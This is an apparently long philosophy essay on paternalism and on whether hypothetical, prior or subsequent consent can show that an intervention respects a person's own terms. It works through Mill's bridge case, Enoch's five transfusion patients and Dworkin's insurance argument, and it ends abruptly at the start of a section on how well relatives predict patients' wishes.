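# Hypothetical, prior and subsequent consent as tests of whether an intervention is on a person's own terms

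## Paternalism, consent and what it means to help on someone's own terms

Paternalism is interference with a person, without that person's consent, for the person's own good. Much of the modern argument about it goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that a person's own good never gives others sufficient reason to compel him, but he allowed one apparent exception. A public officer sees a man about to step onto a bridge that the officer knows is unsafe. The man does not know this, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought that the officer, or anyone else there, could seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

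The man wants both to cross the bridge and to stay out of the water, and he has not noticed that he cannot do both. The officer thwarts the first desire for the sake of the second, guessing that the man would rank them the same way. If the bridge is certain to give way, that guess is very safe. Mill allowed the officer to stop him only when the danger is certain. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger, so the officer may only warn him, unless the man is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

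Most unasked help is closer to the risky bridge than to the doomed one. Helpers who cannot point to consent at the time tend to say that the person they helped would have agreed, that she agreed last year, or that she will approve later. They mean to show that the help was on her own terms, judged by her values rather than by the helper's view of what is good for her.

### Soft and hard paternalism

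Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. The helper interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and acts only because the helper believes it will make the person better off or promote the person's interests or values. An intervention can lack consent even if nobody has refused it, because someone who doesn't know what the helper is doing neither consents nor refuses. The man on the bridge is roughly in that position, since nobody has offered him help that he could turn down. It is less clear whether the officer meets the condition about liberty. A reader who accepts Mill's account of liberty could say that the officer takes no liberty from the man, and so is not acting paternalistically.

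Dworkin nonetheless uses the bridge to explain the difference between soft and hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only with choices that are uninformed or impaired. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes these as actions that the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. A hard paternalist will also override informed and voluntary choices. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can tell him about the bridge. The soft paternalist holds him until somebody finds out whether he knows its condition, but must let him go if he does know and wants to kill himself. The hard paternalist thinks that, at least sometimes, it is permissible to keep holding him even then.

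### What consent does

The officer needs a special justification because seizing people is normally wrong, since they have not consented. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, calls consent morally valid when it makes otherwise impermissible conduct permissible. A hairdresser may cut a client's hair because the client agreed to it, but would wrong a stranger on the bus by doing the same, even if the haircut was good. Most philosophers accept that consent has this effect only if the person is informed and nobody has coerced her.

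According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial medical intervention on a capable adult is impermissible without her valid consent, leaving aside cases of severe danger to third parties. This holds even if the intervention would help her, her physicians recommend it, and she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. The entry also includes a case in tension with Mill's bridge example. A capable patient misunderstands a simple medical fact and so refuses a safe, beneficial operation that would prevent a moderate disability. There is no time to correct him, but current medical practice still forbids the staff to strap him down and operate.

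This patient looks a lot like the man on the bridge. He is misinformed, the harm is close, and nobody can correct him in time. Some philosophers conclude that doctors may sometimes force care in cases roughly like this. Joel Feinberg argued that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary. Others think that a person's refusal of an intervention in their body counts even when they lack the information to give valid consent. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, provides terms for this second view by dividing autonomy into sovereignty, having the last say over a matter, and nonalienation, living by one's own deep commitments. An operation could fit everything the patient cares about and still deny him the last say.

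The officer in Mill's bridge example grabs a man's arm for a minute, and the man has not refused. The surgeon cuts into a patient who has refused out loud. It is hard to tell from the example alone how much Mill's verdict depends on those two facts, which is a reason for some suspicion when anyone applies it directly to a hospital case.

### Internal and external paternalism

The man's mistake about the planks was a mistake of fact. People can also be wrong about what matters, or at least others may think so, and then it is harder to say whose terms the help is on. Dworkin compares two people about to jump out of a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground. The other knows he will fall and jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Stopping the first serves an aim he already has, but stopping the second means disputing his aims, and then it matters by what standard the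 helper disputes them.

Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, uses two medical cases to distinguish the possible standards. In one, a Jehovah's Witness has refused blood products on religious grounds, but a physician gives them during an operation anyway because their society considers such beliefs mistaken. In the other, a fall from a horse has paralysed Mr. R. from the neck down, and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

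The physician and the intern both propose to override a patient, Mr. R., for his own good. The physician's standard comes from outside Mr. R.'s outlook, which Ben-Moshe calls external paternalism. The intern's is a form of internal paternalism because it comes from Mr. R.'s own outlook, though not his outlook this week. Helping someone on her own terms means using an internal standard.

Ben-Moshe allows two versions of the person to set the internal standard. The "true self" consists of the stable core values that are most deeply a person's own, and the evidence for it lies mostly in the past, as with the remark to the wife. The "ideal self" is the same person with more imagination or more consistency, and the evidence for it lies mostly in the future. For example, Mr. R. might want the ventilator off as soon as possible but also insist that he most values seeing his son get married next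 year. These wishes are incompatible, and one can hope that he would notice this on reflection.

Ben-Moshe asks why a patient should mind being overruled by his supposed true self any less than being overruled by a stranger. He answers that it depends on whether the patient could come to accept the true self's standard by deliberating from the values he has now. Agreement that follows a blow on the head with a hammer, or a nonrational conversion, does not count. The helper should therefore avoid anything that damages the person's ability to deliberate. And if Mr. R. talks his situation through over an extended period and still prefers to die, his physicians should concede that this may be what he really values. This seems the most important part of the account because it gives the helper a way to find out that he was wrong, whereas otherwise he could tell anyone he overruled that their true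 self would thank him.

External standards can still slip in easily. C. L. Ten's discussion of Mill, the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, gives the example of the argument that compulsory seat belts are a trivial imposition while a ban on mountaineering would not be. Many people who drive without a belt would say that they value doing so more than their critics suppose. Ten argues that we credit climbers with large benefits because we admire them, and assume that people get little out of activities we disapprove of. A helper can do this sincerely, believing that he is only applying the other person's values.

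The distinction between internal and external paternalism does not match the one between soft and hard. Mr. R. is informed and capable, so by the usual definition the intern is a hard paternalist, although an internal one. Ben-Moshe would rather widen soft paternalism to include choices that are "not fully their own". But the wider definition requires a theory of who someone really is, which we don't need in order to check whether a man knows that a bridge is rotten. It is probably better to ask separately how good the choice was and whose values the helper is using to correct it.

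### The three tests and present consent

Present consent depends on whether the person agrees or refuses at the time of the intervention. Hypothetical, prior and subsequent consent substitute for it when the helper cannot get an answer, or when the person refuses and the helper wants to go ahead anyway.

| Kind of consent | When the person gives it | The question on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Before the seizure, with enough time for his mind or situation to change | Did he ever ask or agree that someone should stop him in a case like this? |
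| Present | As the officer reaches for him | Does he agree now? |
| Subsequent | After the seizure | Does he accept it once he has seen the bridge? |
| Hypothetical | Never | Would he agree if he knew the state of the bridge? |

The boundary between prior and present consent is a bit blurry. Sun points out that people always consent at least moments before the act, so consent counts as "prior" only when the gap is long enough for something to change. Mill's officer and the man he stops are presumably strangers with no earlier agreement, but a friend might have one. Dworkin's early essay *Paternalism* describes a man who knows he breaks his resolutions under temptation and asks a friend to ignore what he says later, as Odysseus asked his crew to do.

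The officer must act before he can have subsequent consent, so at the time he can only forecast it. In the same essay Dworkin describes parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, distinguishes subsequent consent from gratitude and ties it to giving up any claim to compensation or right to press charges. On this account, forecasting gratitude isn't enough, because the man on the bank could be delighted to be alive and still want the officer to pay for his torn coat.

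Nobody ever gives hypothetical consent, so unlike prior and subsequent consent, it has no place on a timeline. It is the claim that a person would agree *if* something were different. Enoch restates Mill's bridge example this way (if the walker had known the state of the bridge, he would have consented or changed his plans) and notes that, as far as he knows, Mill did not. The condition varies from case to case. For a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room, it is "if she were conscious". In arguments about the authority of the state, it is often "if he were rational", which leaves much more room for the speaker's own opinion.

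In Mill's bridge case, the choice of test makes little difference, because the man would agree to be stopped if he knew the bridge was unsafe and will almost certainly approve afterwards. The tests can disagree in other cases. Suppose a man who suffers from depression asks his brother to keep him off the bridge if he ever heads there in a bad state. A year later he does, knowing that it is unsafe, and his brother drags him back while he protests. A month after that, he tells his brother that he has no complaint. The brother has prior and subsequent consent, but not present consent. Whether he has hypothetical consent depends largely on which condition we choose. If we ask what the man would want if he knew about the bridge, he would still refuse, since he did know. If we ask what he would want if he were not depressed, he would probably consent.

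### Three jobs a test can do

Suppose the man passes one of these tests because he would have agreed. People often use such facts to support quite different conclusions. Enoch insists on separating the kinds of moral difference that hypothetical consent might make, and the same separation works for prior and subsequent consent. The three most important kinds are permission, evidence and mitigation.

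Ordinary valid consent gives permission. If meeting a test can also give permission, then the officer who meets it has not wronged the man by seizing him.

Hypothetical consent can play a more modest role as evidence that an intervention is right. Enoch gives the example of a believer who asks what Jesus would do. She can treat the answer as a very good sign of what is right without thinking that Jesus's doing it makes it right. Similarly, a man's hypothetical agreement to being stopped may be a good sign that stopping him serves his values. Mill treated even actual choices this way when he discussed people who sell themselves into slavery. He took a person's voluntary choice as evidence that the thing chosen is desirable to him, or at least endurable. But a man's choice to step onto a bridge he believes is sound is very poor evidence that he is willing to fall.

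Good evidence that an intervention serves someone's aims does not give others permission to carry it out. The staff could be quite sure that the operation serves the misinformed patient's aims, and they still may not strap him down. The same issue arises for AI systems powerful enough to act on people's behalf. The encyclopedia entry on informed consent already imagines patients who refuse treatment that a language model predicts they will be glad to have had.

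Mitigation means that an act is still wrong but less gravely so, or that the person who did it deserves less blame. Enoch suggests that someone who thinks all boxing is wrong will still think a punch is worse if the other person never agreed to fight. A person can also be blameless even though consent was missing. Chwang imagines a patient who has refused surgery and a surgeon whom malicious meddlers have tricked into believing that the patient agreed. The patient did not consent, but it is hard to blame the surgeon for that.

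The officer could be in the surgeon's position if the man on the bridge is an engineer who knows exactly how rotten it is, has come to test it, and is furious at being seized. Ten thinks the seizure was still justified, provided the officer did not know the man would object, and that only holding him any longer would be wrong. Chwang describes two ways of judging such cases. If right and wrong depend on the actual facts, the officer wronged the engineer but is not to blame. If they depend on what the officer could reasonably expect, he acted rightly. Chwang does not choose between them, and asks only that people use the same one for prior and subsequent consent. Either way, the officer has a defence, but he did not help the engineer on the engineer's own terms.

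## Hypothetical consent: what a person would agree to

A woman arrives unconscious in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. She can't consent to one, but nearly everyone thinks the doctor may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch finds two main objections to this explanation in the literature. The first is that consent nobody gave can't justify treatment the way actual consent does. The second is that whatever would have led the woman to agree is already a good enough reason to treat her, so her hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

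### Agreements that nobody made

Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, the writer on paternalism) gave the best-known statement of the objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement. He was replying to John Rawls, who argued that the principles of justice are the ones that self-interested people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes and ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth, and would sell it for $100 if anyone offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. He was lucky that nobody made an offer, but a court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

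Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this objection the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it. Her example is a man who weeds someone's garden without asking and then demands $25 because the owner would have agreed to pay that much. Even if he is right about the owner, he isn't entitled to the money. Enoch explains such cases by saying that consent is a power that has an effect only when somebody uses it, just as water relieves thirst only when it is actually there.

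Ronald Dworkin made an exception for emergencies. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that fact helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids it and condemns the doctor. His will already inclined that way at the time, so he lost nothing when the doctor didn't consult him. The owner of the painting does lose something, because the buyer is using Monday's ignorance against him on Wednesday, when he knows better and says no. So the standard indictment is much stronger against someone who cites a hypothetical agreement to overrule a real refusal than against someone who had nobody to ask. (The man with the weeds could have rung the doorbell.)

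### The reasons behind the agreement

The other objection applies even in emergencies. Ronald Dworkin illustrates it with a poker game in which the players notice, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it beforehand", but his real argument is that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible, and he could make that argument without mentioning agreement. If the second player would have agreed only because he was desperate to play and would have accepted any rule, his hypothetical agreement wouldn't support throwing the hand in.

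Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Trolley Problem*, a chapter of her book *The Realm of Rights*, makes the same point about medicine. A tree has crushed David's leg and knocked him out, and he will live only if a doctor cuts the leg off immediately. Thomson argues that David's hypothetical consent is neither sufficient nor necessary to make this permissible. A man with the mad idea that he killed Cock Robin might consent to having his throat slit for it, but that wouldn't make it permissible. And if the doctor managed to shake David awake, he might refuse because he was in too much pain to think clearly, but we would hardly conclude that the doctor must let him die. Thomson thinks the operation is permissible because David will live only if the doctor operates, and nothing about him, such as a deep religious conviction, outweighs this. She calls his hypothetical consent an "epiphenomenon",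 a by-product of the facts that make the operation permissible.

The two counterexamples seem weaker than the claim about by-products. Even actual consent from the man who wants his throat slit couldn't make it permissible, and David's actual refusal would not count for much if he gave it while delirious with pain. So the examples may only show that hypothetical consent has to meet the same standards as actual consent. Arthur Kuflik, whom Enoch cites with approval, adds that something can matter morally without being necessary or sufficient for any particular verdict.

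Enoch restates the claim about by-products as the Transitivity Argument. Its "Normative Upshot" is the conclusion someone uses hypothetical consent to establish, such as that the transfusion is permissible. Its "Underlying Reasons" are what would lead the person to consent.

1. The Normative Upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would give that consent in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
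3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. (If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.)
4. Therefore, the Normative Upshot holds in virtue of the Underlying Reasons.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the Normative Upshot.

The doctor may treat the woman because she would agree to the treatment, and she would agree because she is afraid of death and wants to get on with her life. Her fear and her plans are therefore enough to justify treating her, without any appeal to consent.

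Someone could reject step 2 by saying that the patient would consent for no reason at all. Enoch finds this implausible. Presumably we chose to imagine her awake or well informed because she would then be more sensitive to the reasons. Someone could also object that "in virtue of" changes its meaning between the steps. A silly motive might cause her to consent without being a good reason to treat her, and then step 2 is about causes while step 1 is about justification. Enoch thinks this objection has some merit, but it doesn't help with a citizen who would accept the state's authority *if he were rational*, because his reasons would then presumably be good ones.

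Enoch's own reply accepts everything up to step 4 and denies that step 5 follows. He compares the argument with a parallel one about science. Biological facts hold in virtue of chemical facts, and chemical facts in virtue of physical ones, but it doesn't follow that chemistry explains nothing in biology. Suppose that any of three physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and that a cell responds in the same way whichever structure the substance has. The best explanation of the cell's response is then that the substance is soluble. Naming the particular structure would be less informative, since the other two would have had the same effect. Philosophers call a property like solubility "multiply realisable".

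Hypothetical consent could also be multiply realisable. The woman might agree to the transfusion because she fears death, always obeys doctors, feels she owes it to her family, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all of these cases, but not in cases where she would refuse, then it matters only that she would agree, whatever her reason. We already treat real consent this way. A surgeon with a valid consent form doesn't ask whether the patient signed it because she wants to live or because she defers to doctors. Enoch adds that the woman's reasons and the doctor's may differ. The unfinished paper gives her a reason to want the blood, while the doctor's reason for giving it may be only that she would want it.

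Enoch says that this reply only makes a defence of hypothetical consent possible. Whether the defence succeeds depends on the imagined condition. It works well for "if he knew about the bridge", since nobody cares why the man would then stay off it, but badly for "if he were rational", since asking what he would rationally agree to may already be asking what reasons he has.

Thomson could also respond that all of the woman's possible reasons belong to cases in which the transfusion is good for her, and that "it is good for her" is as general as "she would agree". Thomson's final account of David is that the doctor may operate because the operation is, on balance, good for him. To show that consent matters independently of the patient's good, Enoch needs patients for whom the treatment is equally good, but some of whom would agree to it and some of whom would refuse.

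### Five patients

Enoch starts with two unconscious patients. One is an ordinary patient who would happily accept a blood transfusion. The other is a Christian Scientist strongly committed, on religious grounds, to refusing it. Enoch stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. Even so, there seems to be some moral difference between transfusing one and transfusing the other.

Thomson would deny that the two are alike. She suggests that operating on a deeply committed Christian Scientist is such a gross invasion that it is bad for him on balance, even though it saves his life. But she admits that this may be too strong, and that his belief alone may rule out the operation. Enoch thinks it can. A believer might agree that surviving would be good for her and still think that she must not accept a blood transfusion. She sees the rule as a prohibition that implies nothing about what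 would make her life go better.

Enoch then adds patients who refuse, or would refuse, for a very different reason, which is that they are terrified of needles.

| Patient | Would agree if conscious? | Would agree if rational? | Is the refusal a deep commitment? | Enoch's view of a transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unconscious | Yes | Yes | Would not refuse | Permissible |
| Needle-anxious, unconscious | No | Yes | No | Permissible |
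| Christian Scientist, unconscious | No | Yes | Yes | Unsure, but more problematic than for the needle-anxious patient |
| Needle-anxious, conscious | No (refuses) | Yes | No | Unsure |
| Christian Scientist, conscious | No (refuses) | Yes | Yes | Unsure, but more problematic than for the needle-anxious patient |

We need to explain how the believers differ from the people who fear needles. The condition "if conscious" doesn't explain it, because neither unconscious refuser would agree if awake. The condition "if rational" doesn't either, because the two cases still feel different even if we stipulate that a rational version of the anxious man wouldn't fear needles and a rational version of the believer wouldn't be a Christian Scientist.

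The difference between the two cases doesn't seem to depend on the anxious man being glad afterwards and the believer being horrified. Enoch points out that the believer may be perfectly happy about the transfusion later, if her religion only forbids her to accept blood and doesn't treat having received it as a bad thing. It still seems worse to transfuse her than to transfuse him. Enoch also thinks that even if the anxious man would be terribly upset to find out, hiding the transfusion from him would be much less problematic than hiding it from her.

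According to Enoch, the difference between them is how each regards their own refusal. The anxious man may see his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to overcome, while the believer sees her religion as part of who she is. Enoch makes this more precise using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Both patients want to avoid the transfusion, perhaps equally strongly, but the believer also wants to have that desire and to act on it, whereas the man wishes he could get rid of his. Enoch therefore says that giving her the blood is "an assault on her very self", while giving it to him is not.

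This also explains why being unconscious matters much less in the believer's case. Once the anxious man passes out, nobody has to hold him down, which removes the main problem with treating him. Nobody has to hold the unconscious believer down either, but treating her still goes against something central to her life.

A person may also be unhappy with a higher-order desire, and then we seem to need a still higher one to settle what she really identifies with. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by adding a decisive commitment, but it isn't obvious how that would work for someone who is unconscious. Enoch doesn't try to settle the matter and relies only on the idea that a commitment is deep when a person's desires at different levels support one another. That is probably enough for his five patients, because he describes them so clearly, but real patients may have more mixed feelings,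 such as being proud of a fear or half ashamed of their faith.

### Who has the last say

Most people would hesitate to treat the conscious anxious man just like the unconscious one, as we could if depth were all that mattered. Enoch explains why with a deliberately trivial example. His daughter worries about his health and sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists that it is his body and his life, and that he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because he should have the last say over the salt in his dinner even though no deep commitment of his is at stake.

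So consent can protect both sovereignty, as with the salt, and nonalienation, as with the believer's religion. Enoch leaves open whether one is more basic than the other. He mainly argues that hypothetical consent can sometimes stand in for actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when it is sovereignty. A doctor who treats a patient as her deepest values require hasn't alienated her from them, whether or not she was able to say so. But if the decision about the salt is Enoch's and he has made it, it doesn't matter what he would have decided under other conditions.

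This explains Enoch's judgments about the five patients. A doctor who goes ahead despite the conscious anxious man's refusal overrides his sovereignty. Doing the same to the conscious believer overrides her sovereignty and also alienates her from her commitments. Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way when patients are unconscious, so only the believer's commitments then give the doctor a reason not to go ahead.

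The distinction also seems to solve a puzzle that Thomson credits to Mark Johnston and writes that she cannot explain. Suppose David has only a passing interest in Christian Science. If he is unconscious, that interest doesn't prevent the doctor from operating. If he is awake, in full possession of his faculties, and refuses because of it, the doctor must not operate. On Enoch's account, a passing interest isn't deep enough to raise a worry about alienation, but a refusal from someone who is awake engages his sovereignty however shallow his reasons are.

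Sex is Enoch's clearest example of a matter in which sovereignty dominates. After someone has said no, the fact that she would have consented under other conditions cannot make it permissible to go ahead. Enoch thinks politics is similar. A dictator might govern in line with the deep commitments of all his subjects, and that would count in his favour, but he would still be a dictator because they have no say. If Enoch is right, theories that base the authority of the state on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

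Peter Railton suggested to Enoch a harder, intermediate case, in which a composer seems to have made a slip in her score. A musician who corrects it is arguably respecting her sovereignty, even though she never asked for the correction. Enoch allows that respecting sovereignty may sometimes require such gentle idealisation. But if the composer is present and insists that the note is right, a musician who changes it can no longer claim to respect her sovereignty, and can at most claim to be loyal to her deep commitments at a moment when she isn't.

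Kuflik had also tied hypothetical consent to autonomy, but Enoch complains that Kuflik missed the obvious difficulty that if a person never made a decision, it is hard to see how anyone could respect her authority by acting on it. Enoch avoids the difficulty by giving up the claim about authority. A helper who relies on hypothetical consent can at best say that he treated someone in keeping with her values. *How nudging upsets autonomy* uses the same distinction to identify a further loss. Nudges steer people by changing how they encounter a choice. A good nudge may leave someone with the last say and living by her own values, but it undermines the connection between the two, since she no longer lives by her values *because* she had the last say. Something similar seems true of the unconscious patient whose doctor guesses right, since she gets the life she wanted but not by choosing it. In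 an emergency that is a small loss, and in most other settings the helper could have avoided it by asking.

### Which conditions to imagine

Anyone using hypothetical consent has to specify the conditions under which the person is imagined to choose. A helper with enough freedom to set those conditions could get almost any answer he liked. Enoch proposes a general test for when idealised responses can legitimately replace actual ones.

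Enoch introduces the test with the theory that being red is just looking red. White things look red under red light, so a defender will probably say instead that red things are those that *would* look red to a normal observer in good light. According to Enoch, this revision is fair only if it is compatible with whatever made the original theory attractive. If the attraction was that colour depends on how things look to actual people, the defender should give up the theory instead. To apply the test to consent, we ask why actual consent matters in the case at hand, and then whether imagined consent could serve the same purpose. If consent matters because of nonalienation, we should imagine conditions that bring out the person's deep commitments and filter out desires she is alienated from. If it matters because of sovereignty, imagined consent can't serve that purpose under any conditions.

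"If conscious" is the weakest condition, and it is too weak because it lets David's agony and the fear of needles affect the answer. "If informed" works well for the man on the bridge, but it is harder to apply when the helper and the patient disagree about the facts. A doctor may sincerely think that a fully informed Jehovah's Witness would know that God doesn't care about transfusions.

In *Rights and Wronging*, a handout for a talk, Vallentyne imagines that the patient hears what the helper believes about her interests and why, though she need not accept any of it. She has unlimited time to think, and she answers from the stable beliefs and values she had when she was last autonomous, even if they are mistaken. A Jehovah's Witness who would still refuse under these conditions counts as refusing, and Vallentyne holds that a transfusion wrongs her even if it is in her best interests.

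Vallentyne also counts hypothetical consent only when the helper cannot reasonably ask. If he can, he must ask, and he needs actual valid consent. Otherwise, he may intervene if the person would consent. Sometimes there is no fact about whether she would, because she might have gone either way. He may then act if the intervention is not against her best interests and she has not validly refused it earlier. It seems sensible to plan for this case, as people often haven't made up their minds about things they have never had to consider.

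More controversially, Vallentyne lets hypothetical consent override an earlier refusal when nobody can reach the person. His example is an unconscious patient who once refused transfusions for fear of AIDS, didn't know that hospitals test blood, and would agree to one if he knew. He acknowledges that standard medical practice doesn't allow this and says that in practice we should require very strong evidence.

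Vallentyne and Enoch both want to respect the patient's own outlook, but their slightly different conditions could lead them to opposite verdicts on the unconscious man who fears needles. Suppose his fear would survive any amount of calm reflection, and he would still refuse the transfusion. Vallentyne's rule then seems to forbid it. Enoch permits it, because the man doesn't identify with the refusal.

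"If rational" is the condition that helpers can abuse most easily. Thomson describes political theorists who want to justify certain rules by consent. Actual people might not consent, so the theorists say that people would if they were clear-headed and free of envy. They infer this from the claim that the rules are to people's *real* advantage, as opposed to what people take to be their advantage. But then, Thomson says, the real advantage justifies the rules, and the theorists could have left consent out. Similarly, a doctor who says that the Christian Scientist would accept blood if she were rational may be saying only that he finds her religion irrational. Enoch notes that the condition is less troublesome if "rational" just means choosing effective means to one's own ends, since then the person still supplies the ends.

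Enoch's own condition, being true to one's deep commitments, keeps the helper's values out better than "if rational" does. But somebody still has to decide which commitments are deep, and Enoch says we may not want the state to do that. In later work, he argues that adaptive preferences causally shaped by injustice suffer from an autonomy deficit. If so, a helper shouldn't take every sincere commitment at face value. But if the helper may discount commitments that he traces to injustice, his own opinions can again have considerable influence, and it is hard to see how to prevent that entirely without also requiring him to defer to commitments that really are the product of mistreatment.

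### Paternalism as an insurance policy

The most influential use of "if rational" in the debate about paternalism is probably Gerald Dworkin's. His early essay on the subject starts from the fact that we all know we are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed and irrational. He argues that it would therefore be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by letting the state restrict us in certain situations for our own good. He judges a paternalistic law by whether fully rational people would accept it as a form of protection.

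He thinks rational people would accept some restrictions on choices that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, such as taking addictive drugs. They would also want protection from decisions they might make under extreme pressure. They wouldn't agree to an absolute ban on suicide, but they might agree to an enforced waiting period or even, though he calls this far-fetched, to a board that would have to meet and talk with the person but couldn't stop him. And they might want protection from dangers they fail to appreciate. He distinguishes several kinds of smoker. One doesn't know the risks and needs information. Another knows them and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so coercion would help him carry out his own aim. A third knows the figures but gives the danger too little weight because it is far off.

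The smoker who gives the danger too little weight is the hard case, and Gerald Dworkin explores it with seat belts (he was writing when drivers could still choose whether to wear them). He admits that he doesn't fasten his own, although he agrees that it is worth the trouble. Another driver knows all the statistics but says that for him the inconvenience outweighs the risk. The case for interfering is stronger with Dworkin, because interference would impose no value on him that he doesn't already hold. But he is inclined to think that the other driver is irrational too. Dworkin reasons that if the man's life plans are like everyone else's, his weighing must be inconsistent with them somewhere, and that if he were badly hurt he would look back and admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so bad.

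The last point is weaker than it looks. In his essay on Rawls, Ronald Dworkin distinguishes between what is in someone's interest given what he knows beforehand and what turns out to be in his interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds can be sensible even if the horse then loses. Similarly, an injured driver will wish he had worn his belt, and an injured mountaineer will wish he had stayed at home, but their regret doesn't show that either of them weighed the risk wrongly when he set out. Yet Gerald Dworkin doesn't want to ban mountaineering, because he thinks it may be central to a climber's idea of who he is. Ten distrusts this kind of comparison, though it is quite close to Enoch's idea of depth.

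Gerald Dworkin sees that the insurance policy is "a more-or-less blank check". He proposes two limits, partly because he has a low opinion of lawmakers. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof about the harm and its probability, and if they can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so even at great expense. These are good limits on a government, but they don't answer the objection that nobody took out the policy. He also writes that people consent to a system of elected government, on the understanding that it may protect their interests in limited ways, which sounds more like actual consent. But he tests particular laws by what fully rational people *would* accept, and this is hypothetical consent, like that of the man who would have accepted $100 for his painting.

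Stark argues that hypothetical consent can justify a principle by showing that people have reason to follow it of their own accord, but that it can't license anyone to force them. Someone who has every reason to have an operation, but undergoes it against her will, has not had it voluntarily. If Stark is right, the insurance argument might show that a seat-belt law is reasonable and that drivers have good reason to buckle up, but the state would need a further argument to justify fining those who don't.

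### When the imagined answer misleads

Enoch's defence depends on a close match between what people would agree to and their deep commitments. He tests this with an example he owes to Alec Walen, in which a weak-willed Christian Scientist, as committed to his religion as anyone, gives in to temptation when he faces death and asks for a blood transfusion. Enoch thinks that if the man is conscious, the doctor should clearly give him the blood, perhaps because of the man's sovereignty. If he is unconscious but *would have* given in, hypothetical consent supports the transfusion even though it goes against his deep commitments.

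Enoch admits that he isn't sure what to do about the weak-willed believer. He suggests that this patient differs both from the steadfast believer and from someone with no religious objection, so hypothetical consent and deep commitment must both matter. This may conflict with his view that we should ignore the unconscious anxious man's hypothetical refusal because it would come from a fear the man doesn't identify with. If the weak-willed believer's "yes" would also come from such a fear, consistency seems to require ignoring it too. One could reply that a wish to go on living is rarely as foreign to a person as a phobia, and that the believer may just have two deep commitments that conflict, but then he is no longer simply weak-willed. Elsewhere Enoch says that he no longer cares whether deep commitment or hypothetical consent wins if someone insists on treating them as rivals.

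Ram Rivlin and an editor of the journal *Ethics* suggested a patient with the opposite problem, who badly wants to live but believes that her religion forbids her to *consent* to a transfusion, though perhaps not to receive one. She would never say yes, but she might be very relieved if nobody asked her. Enoch finds it unclear what she is most deeply committed to. He suggests setting such cases aside and considering only people whose reasons for consenting concern the treatment itself.

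The last case comes from an unpublished paper by Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch discusses. A colleague is away from her office, and you would like to borrow a book from her shelf. She would gladly say yes if you asked, but she would resent it if you took the book without asking. It seems that you shouldn't take the book, even though she would consent if asked, because she cares about being asked and that happens only in the imagined situation.

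Enoch's remedy is to ask what an ideal advisor would say instead of what she would say. The advisor knows what the colleague cares about and recommends how others should treat her as she actually is. Since nobody has asked the actual colleague, the advisor would presumably say to leave the book alone. Enoch uses the same device to explain why hypothetical consent can't justify sex. The advisor very plausibly wouldn't want it for a person who hasn't actually consented, because having the last say about sex is itself one of our deepest commitments. Vallentyne's rules lead to the same conclusion about the book more directly. You can probably reach your colleague by phone, in which case only her actual consent counts. If you can't, the imagined consent must be to this particular act in its actual circumstances, including the fact that you didn't ask.

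Most people who arrive unconscious at a hospital presumably don't feel about transfusions as the colleague feels about her books, and care more about surviving than about being consulted. A few might not, but the doctor can only judge whether her patient is one of them from what the patient has said in the past or from somebody's guess. Such guesses are often less accurate than families expect.

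## How well others can predict what a person would agree to

When a patient cannot decide for herself and has left no instructions, doctors in many countries ask a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have, even if the relative would prefer something else. Bioethicists call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits it into a counterfactual question (what would the patient decide in her present situation if she were able to?) and a moral claim (that others should act on the answer). Even if Enoch is right that hypothetical consent sometimes justifies treatment, a doctor can't apply this idea without an answer to the counterfactual question.

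Predicting what a person would agree to can be very hard. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She depends on artificial nutrition. Her husband and parents presumably all know her well, but they strongly disagree about whether she would want it to continue.

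### How often relatives get it right

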